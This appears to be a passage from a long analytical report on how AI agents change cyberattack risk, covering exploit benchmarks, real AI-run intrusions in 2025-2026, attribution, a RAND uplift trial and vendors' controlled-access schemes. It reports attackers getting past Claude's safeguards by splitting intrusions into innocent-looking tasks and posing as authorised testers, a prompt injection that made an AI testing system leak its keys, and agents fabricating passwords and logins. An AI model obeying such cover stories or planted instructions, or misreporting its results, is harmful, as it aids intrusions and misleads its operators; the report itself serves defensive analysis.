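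A zero-day can get an attacker past a stage that would stop everyone else. The US National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly used EternalBlue, an attack on a flaw in Windows, for more than five years before a group called the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017. A month later, the WannaCry ransomware used it to spread around the world. A company that tested its Windows machines in 2015 would almost certainly have missed the flaw.

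Information stolen in one intrusion can guide the next. In August 2022, an intruder stole source code and technical documents from the password manager LastPass. Only four of the company's engineers had access to the keys for its backups. The intruder used stolen information to attack the home computer of one of them, and then copied customers' encrypted password vaults.

There seems to be no public case of an attacker training a model on private hacking data. The nearest evidence is an experiment by Wei and colleagues, who improved an agent by training it on records of just 33 solved practice tasks. A state with decades of records from real operations could presumably do much better.

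To rehearse an attack on a copy of the target, an attacker has to know what to copy. The *New York Times* reported in 2011 that Israel had tested the Stuxnet worm on centrifuges virtually identical to those in Iran's nuclear programme.

Some of these three kinds of help lose more value than others as AI improves. Suppose a flaw lies in one of 1,000 files, and an agent can check a file for $1. A hint that narrows the search to ten files cuts the cost of a full search from $1,000 to $10, saving $990. If the cost of checking a file falls to one cent, the same hint saves only $9.90. But a better AI still can't guess a long random password, so having the password is worth as much as before unless the attacker finds another way in.

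### Giving the same agent more or less information

Researchers can measure how much a piece of information helps an agent by running the agent with and without it. Official descriptions of flaws appeared decisive in an early experiment, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024). An agent using GPT-4 exploited 13 of 15 publicly known flaws (87%) when it had their descriptions, and one (7%) when it didn't. Later studies used more flaws and varied the information more finely.

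*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 1,507 past flaws from 188 open-source projects. The agent must write an input that triggers the flaw. At Level 0, it gets only the source code. Level 1 adds a written description of the flaw, Level 2 adds a record of where the program crashes, and Level 3 adds the patch. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses 40 flaws for which organisations had paid rewards. Its agents always have the source code, and at successive levels they also receive the flaw's general category, the title of the bug report, and finally the full report.

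Liu and colleagues tested attacks on running systems. For websites, the agent first gets only an address, then a list of the vulnerable pages, then the type of flaw on each. Inside a network, it starts with one address, then gets a map, then details of specific weaknesses, such as where to find leaked passwords.

Three other studies each compared two conditions. *AXE* (Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) attacked 40 web applications with and without the source code and the type and location of the flaw. *AgentXploit* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent the source code of AI-agent software containing 72 known flaws, with or without a description of each flaw. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) asked agents either to find and repair flaws from source code alone, or to repair them after receiving an input that crashes the program.

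| Study | Model | With less information | With more information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 3.5% (source code) | 9.4% (plus description) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% (source code) | 67.5% (plus full bug report) |
| Sajadi and colleagues | GPT-4o | 7.5% (running application) | 25% (plus source code, flaw type and location) |
| Liu and colleagues, websites | GPT-5.5 | 16.1% (address) | 33.0% (plus hints) |
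| Liu and colleagues, networks | GPT-5.5 | 31.7% (entry point) | 46.3% (plus hints) |
| Liang and colleagues | GPT-5.1-Codex | 59.3% (source code) | 88.0% (plus description) |
| Shi and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 65.9% (source code) | 87.1% (plus crashing input) |

The 9.4% figure comes from Inspect Evals' *CyberGym* page, which compares a rerun of the benchmark with the original results. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the crash record and the patch raised GPT-4.1's success rate well above that.

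More information helped in every study, but it multiplied success by less in the later ones. In 2024, the description multiplied GPT-4's success by about 12, while in the three studies of GPT-5-series models, extra information multiplied success by between 1.3 and 2.1. As with harnesses, part of this fall is inevitable when scores start higher, so comparing failures is more useful. The description removed 70% of the failures in Liang and colleagues' study, and the crashing input removed 62% in Shi and colleagues'. On Liu and colleagues' websites and networks, hints removed only about 20%. When a strong model reads source code, it seems to fail mainly because it doesn't find the flaw, which explained 20 of the 29 failures in one of Liang and colleagues' runs.

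The scoring exaggerates some of these gaps. CyberGym gives credit only for the listed flaw, so an agent that finds a different one is scored as failing. Shi and colleagues counted both outcomes and found that GPT-5.4, given only source code, found and repaired some flaw in 65.9% of tasks, but its repair also fixed the listed one in only 22.2%. An attacker would usually accept any flaw that works, so the larger figure is the better guide to what a poorly informed attacker can find. However, it counts flaws that crash programs, and crashing a program is often far short of taking it over.

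Developers' published scores can mislead in the opposite direction. According to depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, the industry mostly publishes results for Level 1, where the agent receives a description of the flaw. Claude Mythos scored 83.1% at this level in April 2026, and several companies have since reported more than 90%. These scores don't measure how likely an agent is to find a flaw that nobody has described.

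### When can an attacker do without the information?

A larger budget can make up for some missing information. When Shi and colleagues limited Claude Opus 4.6 to $10 per task, it succeeded in 37.9% of tasks when given only the source code and 84.1% when also given the crashing input. Without the limit, those rates rose to 62.6% and 85.8%. The extra spending halved the gap because it went mostly on searching, which the agent didn't need to do when it had the crashing input.

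More attempts can also help. In Liu and colleagues' tests without hints, GPT-5.5 found 28.2% of the website flaws in at least one of three attempts, close to its average of 33.0% per attempt with hints. Inside networks, the figures were 43.9% and 46.3%. An attacker with three attempts and no hints may therefore do nearly as well as one with hints and a single attempt. Some hints are also easy to guess. Zhang and colleagues point out that there are fewer than 1,000 official categories of software flaw, so an attacker who doesn't know the category could run the agent once for each. Across all their agents, giving them the category alone raised the total rewards for the flaws found from $9,700 to $18,705.

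In Sajadi and colleagues' study, even after five runs without the extra information, the older model had exploited only 10% of the applications, compared with 25% in one run with it. The comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of the extra information, because the version of the agent without source code also lacked the part that reads it.

The strongest models may now need little help on public benchmarks. *CVE-Bench* (2025), the source of Sajadi and colleagues' 40 applications, reported that agents exploited up to 13% of the flaws without a description and 25% with one. *CyberEvolver* (2026) gives lower figures for the same study, 10% and 12.5%, a gap of only 2.5 percentage points. It also reports that in February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded 90% of the time on 34 of the tasks with neither a description nor the source code, so a description could have added at most ten points.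 But those flaws had been public since mid-2024, so the model's training data may have included information about them. Shi and colleagues checked for this effect on their own tasks and found no significant difference between flaws disclosed before and after a model's training data ended.

A tested attack method can help an attacker more than knowing which flaw to attack. In *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five penetration-testing agents, all using the same model, against 50 web flaws. Without help, the agents identified 48% to 58% of the flaws. When an agent failed to identify a flaw, the researchers gave it the flaw's official identifier, and the agents then exploited 48% to 66%. With a library of verified attack templates as well, they exploited 62% to 90%. A state with a private library of working attacks would have a similar advantage on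 flaws that nobody else knows about.

The evidence on source code is less clear, because the comparison in *AXE* combines the code with the flaw's type and location. Attackers can manage without it, though. *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (Lee, Kim and Zhang, 2026) tested agents on compiled commercial Windows software, without the source code. Standard coding agents found at least 49 of the 64 vulnerable functions but produced no verified crashes. A specialised agent found all 64 and produced verified crashes in 67.5% of cases. Keeping source code secret may therefore give a company less protection than it expects, although a thief who stole the code would probably save time and need less specialised tools.

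### When does information hurt?

The lower and upper bounds depend on extra resources never hurting an attacker, who can leave them unused. For an AI agent, that holds only if it can tell which information to ignore. Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* describes an agent that investigated a real intrusion and was given three web directories as a starting point. The agent made about 500 tool calls in an hour, stayed with those directories, and found nothing. A human investigator searched more widely and found the way in within about five minutes. It was an exposed management page with a default password, and it gave access to the cloud credentials the intruder had used.

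Sajadi and colleagues found something similar on a smaller scale. In four of the 25 failures they analysed, the flaw's official category misled the agent about what the flaw would let an attacker do. In *CVE-Bench*, one agent did better without descriptions because it was free to find easier flaws than the ones described. A company that gives its testing agent an outdated network map may therefore get a worse test than if it had provided no map. Running the agent with and without the map would reveal this, but would cost twice as much.

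An agent may also fail to look for information that is already public. In Wiz Research and Irregular's ten challenges, three models from 2025 solved all but one. The exception required searching a company's public code repositories for leaked passwords, and none of the agents did so. An attacker who had already collected such passwords could have used them to get in immediately.

### Why such information is hard to put into a test

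The defender often doesn't know what has leaked. If the manufacturer has 1,000 employees and each has an independent 0.1% chance of having a working password in criminal hands, the chance that at least one does is 63%. The company changes a password when it learns of a leak, so the leaks that remain useful to attackers are mostly those it hasn't discovered.

Suppose a test from outside the network suggests a 2% chance of success, while an attacker with an employee's password would have a 40% chance. If there's a 30% chance that the attacker has a password, the overall probability is 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 40%, or 13.4%, nearly seven times the result of the outside test. The company can measure the 40% by giving its agent a password, as tests that start from a simulated breach do, but it can't measure the 30% by attacking its own network.

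Zero-days are harder still. If the manufacturer's tester finds one in a commercial product, the manufacturer will report it and the vendor will fix it, so the zero-days that remain are the ones no tester has reported. A state that has one could reveal it to make a test realistic, but the zero-day would then lose much of its value. It would keep some, because not everyone installs patches promptly. Microsoft released a patch for the EternalBlue flaw two months before WannaCry spread, and many machines still didn't have it.

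### Judging a rival state

In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), the political scientists Green and Long study when a state will show a rival a secret military capability. Revealing it may deter the rival, but it also gives the rival a chance to counter it. A state is more willing to reveal a capability if it has others that can do the same job, or if the rival couldn't do much in response. States have more reason to hide their access to a rival's computer network, because the rival can usually remove the intruder and repair the flaw once it knows about them.

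The capabilities a state displays are a biased sample of those it has. If a defence ministry used AI to attack its own systems and compared the results with a rival's known operations, the comparison would include only the operations the rival chose to reveal or failed to hide.

The hardest case is nuclear command, the networks that leaders use to make decisions about nuclear weapons and send orders to the forces. Deterrence depends on a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, say a state could undermine this ability by destroying all of its rival's weapons at once, disabling the command networks, or building strong enough missile defences. The rival can see much of a missile defence system, but an intruder inside a command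 network leaves nothing that satellites can detect.

Gartzke and Lindsay explain why this is dangerous in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (2017). A state can threaten a rival with nuclear weapons that the rival knows about, but it can't use secret access to the rival's command network to make it back down, because proving that the access exists would let the rival close it. So the rival goes into a crisis believing that its weapons will work, the state with access believes that they won't, and both may refuse to give way. Gartzke and Lindsay give the example of Canopy Wing, an American Cold War programme for disrupting Soviet military command, which reportedly lost its value after an American soldier sold the details to East Germany.

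A long quiet period is almost no evidence that a command network is safe. Suppose a government thinks there's a 20% chance that a rival has hidden access. If a rival with access would stay hidden 98% of the time, seeing nothing lowers the estimate only to 19.7%. A failed AI attack on the government's own network is better evidence, but only to the extent that the test would have found the rival's route. If the test had a 70% chance of missing that route, a failed attack lowers the estimate from 20% to about 15%. If the route depends on a zero-day, a bribed technician or equipment altered before delivery, the test would almost certainly miss it.

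The attacker is uncertain too. It can rehearse on a copy of the rival's network, but it can't be sure that the copy is accurate or that it knows about every backup channel. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe a report that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. Winter-Levy notes that even one surviving submarine could carry enough warheads to make a victory meaningless. Similarly, an attack on a command network that works on nine channels out of ten may still leave the rival able to retaliate.

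This doubt should make a deliberate first strike less likely. It does less to prevent the kind of crisis Gartzke and Lindsay describe, in which each side is somewhat too confident and neither intends a nuclear war. A government judging a rival should treat AI tests of its own command network as useful for finding flaws but nearly useless for estimating what the rival can do. Planning for the loss of some channels is safer, whatever the test results.

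### What does the defender know that the attacker doesn't?

The manufacturer has the source code for its own devices and applications, along with network maps, lists of accounts, and logs from its machines. Few outsiders have any of this. In tests by Liang and colleagues, the agent could read all of the code. They describe these tests as a model of review before release, and warn that such access doesn't represent a typical external attacker. Such a test can find flaws that most attackers would miss.

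Suppose the manufacturer's own software has 20 flaws. With the source code, the manufacturer's AI finds each flaw with probability 0.9, while an outsider's AI finds each with probability 0.2. If the searches are independent and the manufacturer fixes every flaw it finds, the outsider has a 33% chance of finding a way in. If the manufacturer's AI lacked the source code and found each flaw with probability 0.5, that chance would be 88%. The defender's information offsets the attacker's when both concern the same flaws and the defender acts first. Even stolen source code can be nearly useless to a thief if the manufacturer has already used it to find and fix the flaws the thief would look for.

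Extra information about a company's own systems doesn't help with flaws in other companies' products. If a manufacturer's staff connect through a commercial remote-access device and the attacker has a zero-day in it, the attacker can get in however well the manufacturer has examined its own code. F5's customers were in this position in 2025, when they could test their settings but didn't have the code that an intruder had taken from F5.

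Network maps are also limited because they show what the administrators intended. An intruder who spent a month inside the network may know about a forgotten server that isn't on any map. Logs could reveal that intruder, but only if the company kept them long enough and someone checked them.

Some information reaches attackers and defenders at the same time. When a vendor releases a patch, attackers can use it to work out what was wrong. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) reports that an agent given only the security patches for 100 Linux kernel flaws could reproduce more than half of the flaws. Defenders have the easier task, since they only have to install the patch, but a hospital that can't restart its equipment until the weekend may still install it too late.

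If an AI with the source code fails to break in, that is weak evidence that a criminal with a password and no code would also fail. The manufacturer would need to repeat the test with an ordinary employee's account, and perhaps again with an administrator's, to test for that case.

The manufacturer can make some secrets useless to an attacker without knowing whether anyone has them. Changing passwords regularly makes previously stolen ones useless, and requiring a second proof of identity would probably have kept Colonial Pipeline's attackers out of the account they used. Dividing the network into sections limits what an intruder can reach with a zero-day in the remote-access device. The manufacturer can test these measures by assuming that a secret has leaked, which is much easier than finding out whether it has.

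## What do real attacks and human trials show about adversaries who use AI?

By attacking its own network with AI, the manufacturer can learn what its own testers can do with AI, but not whether criminals and spies use it as well or better. The 2026 essay *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* lists six sources of evidence on attackers' use of AI and discusses which of them will last.

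| Source | What it can show | What it misses | Outlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluations | How well a model does a defined task, and how fast models improve | Live defenders and untidy real networks | Models master new tests quickly, so designers must keep building harder ones |
| Defenders' own use of AI | What AI finds in real systems | Attackers' different tools, and results that companies keep private | Likely to last, but commercial interests affect what companies publish |
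| Public attack tools | Methods that anyone can use | Better tools that sophisticated attackers keep to themselves | Uncertain, since developers may withhold or sell their tools |
| Underground forums | What criminals buy and what they think of it | Sophisticated attackers, who rarely post | May fade as criminals move to private channels |
| Incident forensics | What happened in a real attack, and sometimes what the AI did | Attacks that nobody notices, reports or fully investigates | May fade as AI gets better at hiding its traces |
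| AI providers' usage logs | Exactly what an attacker asked a model to do | Anyone who runs an open-weight model | May fade as attackers leave hosted models |

The essay predicts that defenders will still know roughly what AI can do but will no longer see how the best attackers use it. If so, the manufacturer will depend more on tests just as those tests become harder to check against real attacks.

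Criminal forums are already a poor guide to how attackers use AI. In forum conversations that Dupont and colleagues collected between January and July 2025, criminals were mostly sceptical that AI helped with attacks. About a year later, John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's Threat Intelligence Group, assumed that every attacker used AI in some way, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. Neither the criminals' opinions nor Hultquist's assumption is a measurement.

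Forensics gives better evidence of AI use when investigators obtain the attacker's own files. The firm Gambit Security got into one attacker's private servers and found the standing instructions the attacker had given to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. More often, investigators have to infer AI use from signs such as commands issued too fast for a human, which an attacker can fake or avoid. Investigators also need someone to call them in, and the essay cites a US Department of Justice finding that victims report only 15% of cybercrime to the police.

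### The GTG-1002 campaign

The best-known case comes from provider logs. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that ran largely on Claude. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group broke into "a handful" of them.

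The attackers built a harness around Claude Code that split each intrusion into small tasks, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself. The attackers also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were running authorised tests. They mostly used ordinary open-source penetration-testing tools.

People chose the targets. They also approved the move from scanning to exploitation, the use of stolen passwords to spread through a network, and the final choice of data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours before a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. But that figure measures the amount of work, and these brief human decisions may have mattered more to the outcome than the hours of scanning.

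Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check every result, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Critics thought that Anthropic had published too little evidence. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, complained that the account contained no indicators of compromise, which are technical details, such as network addresses, that other companies can use to check whether the same attacker has targeted them. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get models to follow instructions so well when everyone else finds the models frustrating. Anthropic also had to correct the request rate in its announcement from thousands per second to several per second.

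Anthropic gave no evidence for the attribution to China either, and nobody outside the company can check the 80% to 90% figure. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in showing that its models are powerful and that its investigators catch abuse. Still, the account is more believable because parts of it embarrass the company, such as the attackers getting past Claude's safeguards with a cover story. Its general picture has also become more believable because other investigators found similar operations in 2026.

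### Attacks reported in 2026

A public database, *AI Hacking Incidents*, listed 289 attacks between January 2023 and 17 November 2026 in which someone had stated or credibly suspected AI use. They include frauds with cloned voices as well as break-ins. The AI carried out at least part of the attack itself in 13 of 80 cases in 2025 and 79 of 177 in 2026. The database classes only 25 of the 289 as attacks that the AI ran on its own. Its maintainers warn that they are counting published reports rather than attacks, and only 57 cases were reported by two or more independent publishers.

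The most discussed case is an attack on Taiwanese government bodies in July, which became public in August. The Israeli security company Dream recovered 1,395 files from the attackers' workspace. *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports Dream's account of 12 waves of attack over about four days, with up to eight agents working in parallel. The agents compromised 85 government accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. When one route failed, they searched published research for other methods, estimated which were most likely to work, and switched to those. Other agents rechecked each finding before the system accepted it.

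Sources disagree about how autonomous the attack was. CNN's *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026) cites experts who believe it was the first known fully autonomous attack on government agencies. But Taiwan's digital ministry described a hybrid of conventional hacking and AI agents, and Cris Thomas of the security company Semgrep told Reuters that a capable person must have chosen the target and set the objective. These accounts could all be true if a person started the operation and the agents then ran without step-by-step instructions.

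Some of the damage is also uncertain. Lagonsin writes that the operation moved into a nuclear safety agency. But Blanchard and Satter (2026), in *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*, report that the agents scanned the agency for vulnerabilities, which is much less serious. Dream refused to share its data with Reuters. The ministry confirmed that AI agents had taken part in attacks on government bodies but didn't confirm Dream's numbers.

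In November, Google made a stronger claim than Dream had. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that Google's analysts named "exploit_agent". It watches widely used software for security patches, works out which flaw each patch repairs, writes an attack, and launches it without a person approving any stage. Data on the attackers' server suggested that they were targeting French media, entertainment and education websites. Somebody still had to build and start the system, so "no human in the loop" applies only to the intrusion.

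Other cases show how fast such attacks can be. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*, a suspected criminal group broke into one organisation's cloud systems and assembled AI agents there, which compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. Trend Micro found from leaked conversations that a group used an AI agent to help compromise six Mexican government bodies in nine days around New Year.

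Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and includes technical indicators for many of them. A French-speaking activist working alone tracked 42 targets around European politics and broke into at least 14. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for data theft and extortion, took about three hours to get from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems. A Chinese-speaking group that Anthropic calls GTG-10007 automated its search for flaws in network equipment and found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. GTG-20006, a Russian-speaking spying operation, used AI at every stage of its attacks on Ukrainian and European governments.

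Switzerland has confirmed its first five attacks with AI agents. Four succeeded, two of them against operators of critical infrastructure, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). The true success rate could be much lower than four in five, because successful attacks are more likely to come to light. Suppose attackers made 100 attempts and ten succeeded. If the authorities heard about 40% of the successes and 1% of the failures, they would know of about five attacks, four of them successful.

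### How firm are the attributions?

Investigators often have good evidence that an attacker used AI and poor evidence of who the attacker was.

| Case | Evidence of AI use | Suspected attacker | Strength of the attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican government bodies | Leaked conversations with the agent | A group that Trend Micro calls SHADOW-AETHER-040 | Separate reports match the same group, but a tracking name isn't an identity |
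| Taiwanese government bodies | Recovered files, and the ministry's own investigation | A Chinese-language operator | Weak: it relies on language, and Dream names no state or group |
| exploit_agent | Code and data from the attackers' server | Russian speakers | Weak: it relies on comments in the code, and Google names no group or state |
| GTG-20006 | Anthropic's logs | Russian state espionage | Moderate: language, targets and methods agree, and public reporting links the actor to a known group |
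| GTG-10007 | Anthropic's logs | Chinese speakers, probably in Changsha, two of them undergraduates | Fairly strong on who they are, weak on whether a state directed them |
| ShinyHunters affiliates | Anthropic's logs | Several criminals, some known by alias | Moderate: shared methods and aims suggest one operation |

The known group in the GTG-20006 case is Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026) notes that the ministry said the attacks came from overseas but didn't say where. Many people write simplified Chinese or Russian without working for a government, and an attacker can have a model write comments in any language.

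Investigators used to treat skill as another clue to an attacker's identity, since few groups outside governments could attack many organisations at once. Anthropic now considers it unreliable, because AI has given lone activists and small criminal groups much of the same ability. If the manufacturer finds that an intruder moved quickly through its network with custom tools, it can no longer conclude that a state was behind the attack.

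### The RAND trial

Unlike case reports, a randomised trial can show whether an attacker would have succeeded without AI, because it gives AI to some people and not to others. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. It gave 157 participants, from novices to people with technical skills, a set of challenges in attacking networks, exploiting operating systems and finding vulnerabilities. Half of the participants had AI. The models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

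The challenges included three complete attack chains. AI raised the share of participants who finished the easiest chain by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. The gains in completing chains were generally not statistically significant, and neither was the gain in speed.

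A statistically insignificant result from a trial of this size doesn't show that AI was useless. Suppose 40 novices worked with AI and 40 without, and about half finished the chain. The 95% margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 22 points, so if the trial measured a gain of 18 points, the true effect could be between a loss of about 4 points and a gain of about 40. On the harder chains, the trial could hardly have detected a modest benefit, because both groups scored close to zero.

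Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues interpret this as "onboarding", meaning that AI gave people basic skills, or the motivation to continue, more than it helped them with every later step. If novice attackers respond the same way, AI will increase the number of people who attempt an attack before it increases the number who finish one. The manufacturer would see clumsy intrusions more often, and a few would succeed.

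Refusals also affected the result, because the trial tested 2025 models with their safeguards on. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request at some point, and 40% of those participants needed at least three follow-up questions. An attacker running a modified open-weight model wouldn't lose time to refusals.

The models in the trial are far weaker than newer ones such as GPT-6.2 Astra, which took over Zero Energy without help. A person who only starts such an agent may achieve more than a trained person could with Claude Opus 4.1. The small gains in the trial are therefore poor evidence about novices now, though they are good evidence about novices in late 2025.

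### What the tests got right

Some features of real attacks appeared in research first. The early Incalmo results came out three months before Anthropic detected GTG-1002 using Claude inside a harness that, like Incalmo, kept track of the attack for the model.

AI agents also made up results in both tests and attacks. Claude told GTG-1002 that it had working passwords when it had invented them, and an agent in Lin and colleagues' university study reported a successful login that never happened. The attackers in Taiwan had some of their agents recheck findings, a job that ARTEMIS gives to a separate module. Attackers seem to solve engineering problems in the same way as researchers, so a good research harness is a reasonable guide to what a competent attacker will have within a year.

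Research on patches was another useful warning. *Patch-to-PoC* tested a method on Linux flaws, and exploit_agent applies the same method to live targets. But after the makers of PHP, a programming language for websites, fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed attacks appeared within days, and most didn't work. The few that work endanger a company that takes a week to install patches.

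GPT-6 Astra improved only slightly in Irregular's evasion tests, which suggested that AI agents would be slow to get better at hiding. Google found that real attackers' automated tools left noisy traces. Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, likewise found that autonomous agents used standard tools and left distinct traces. The evidence from real attacks is biased, however, because investigators can study only the attacks they detect.

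Attackers often use public tools that defenders can run too. Google saw attackers use PentAGI, an open-source attack framework, against Asian organisations and an American aerospace organisation. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) describes another such tool used against Japanese targets. If PentAGI breaks into the manufacturer's network in a test, the board can be confident that many criminals could too.

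### Why has use lagged behind capability?

By late 2025, test scores had risen much faster than the number of autonomous attacks. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that the best score on Cybench rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. On Irregular's own hardest tasks, the success rate rose from near zero to about 60% within months. Irregular attributed the slower growth in attacks to the difference between a well-defined puzzle and an untidy network. Models could write the right command, but they lost track of long attacks, as in Singer and colleagues' tests, and failed to change course when they reached a dead end.

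*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. 69% of the accounts used Claude to develop attack capabilities, mainly malware, and only 6.5% used it to spread from one machine to others inside a network. Models with a suitable harness could already do this in tests, but most attackers had not built one or didn't need one.

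Guru and colleagues scored each account by how much the AI helped and how much harm it could do. The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Some of the increase may come from better detection, and Anthropic devised the score itself. But the attackers also asked for less help with building malware and more with finding accounts and extracting data, which are tasks for someone already inside a network.

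The strongest models are almost absent from the known cases. As of August 2026, Anthropic had found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models, only on the weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Safeguards and limits on access probably explain much of this. Attackers may also have had little need for a stronger model. The agents in Taiwan used no undisclosed flaws, and some of the passwords they guessed came from employees' identification numbers. A hardened range such as Zero Energy shows what a model can do at its best, which is far more than most break-ins require.

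The lag therefore should not reassure the manufacturer much. Attackers can already use ordinary models to exploit its network if it has the weaknesses that the Taiwanese bodies had. If it doesn't, they can switch to stronger AI when they run out of easy targets. Some may already have done so without being noticed, because an attacker who uses an open-weight model and has good operational security would not appear in Anthropic's logs or most forensic reports.

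Zero-days are the clearest example of the lag getting shorter. In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* described what Google believed was the first zero-day attack developed with AI. Google counted 22 zero-days in use by attackers in August, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. The count doesn't show how many involved AI, but the increase fits what AISI, Irregular and others were finding about models' ability to discover flaws.

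### Methods that the tests left out

In the ranges described earlier, an agent attacks a fixed network from a given starting point. Several real attackers gained their advantage in ways these ranges can't measure.

Before using its malware, GTG-20006 had AI agents test it against security products and rewrite it until none detected it. Zero Energy ran endpoint protection, but no attacker had spent weeks practising against that product beforehand. If the manufacturer's security software stops a test agent, it may not stop an attacker who bought the same software to practise on.

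Some attackers reached their targets through a third party. GTG-20006 compromised at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi to reach Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers when they travelled. One ShinyHunters affiliate broke into a software provider and used that access to take data from about 200 of its customers, none of whom could have found that route by testing their own networks.

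The most original development is the theft of access to AI. A Russian-speaking criminal, GTG-50020, planted instructions that made an AI vendor's automated testing system reveal its keys, the codes that let software use a paid AI service. The attacker then tried similar methods on about 30 AI companies in four days to reach an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt failed. ShinyHunters affiliates used a key stolen from one victim for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

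An attacker with a stolen key to an AI account gets free computing power, and the requests appear to come from a legitimate customer. The account could even belong to the manufacturer under attack, which would then be billed for the attacker's usage. Because the attacker doesn't pay, estimates of what an attack costs are a poor guide to how long the attacker will continue.

Some attackers don't need to take over any machines. India's cyber agency has warned of AI-assisted attacks that misuse trusted business processes to trigger unauthorised payments, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026). A criminal could get the manufacturer's accounts department to pay a false invoice without touching the customer database, which was all the weekend test checked.

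## How does controlled access to frontier AI change the estimate?

AI developers increasingly reserve their strongest hacking models for approved users, or give those users versions with fewer safeguards. This controlled access is meant to let defenders use AI that criminals can't get. But some attackers will find ways around the restrictions, and a company that can't get approval may test with weaker AI than its attackers have.

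### Anthropic's and OpenAI's access schemes

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic wanted defenders to fix such flaws before other developers' models could find them. By June, about 200 organisations had access. The technology news site Techzine reported that they included NATO and the EU's cyber agency.

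On 9 June, Anthropic released the next version in two forms. Fable 5 went to the general public. *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (Axios, 2026) reports that it blocks some high-risk cyber requests and sends them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 went to Glasswing members, and Anthropic described it as the same underlying model "with the safeguards lifted in some areas". *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that the US government ordered Anthropic that month to bar foreign nationals from Mythos under export controls. Mythos 5 was unavailable for a time before Anthropic restored it to a set of US organisations.

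Since October, companies outside Glasswing have been able to apply for Mythos-class models through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which has three tiers. OpenAI's scheme began in February 2026 with automated identity checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. It is now part of a programme called Daybreak, and OpenAI divides access into Blue and Red.

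| Tier | Who can apply | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether reported flaws are real |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised penetration tests, red teaming, writing exploits |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
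| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking flaws and patches |
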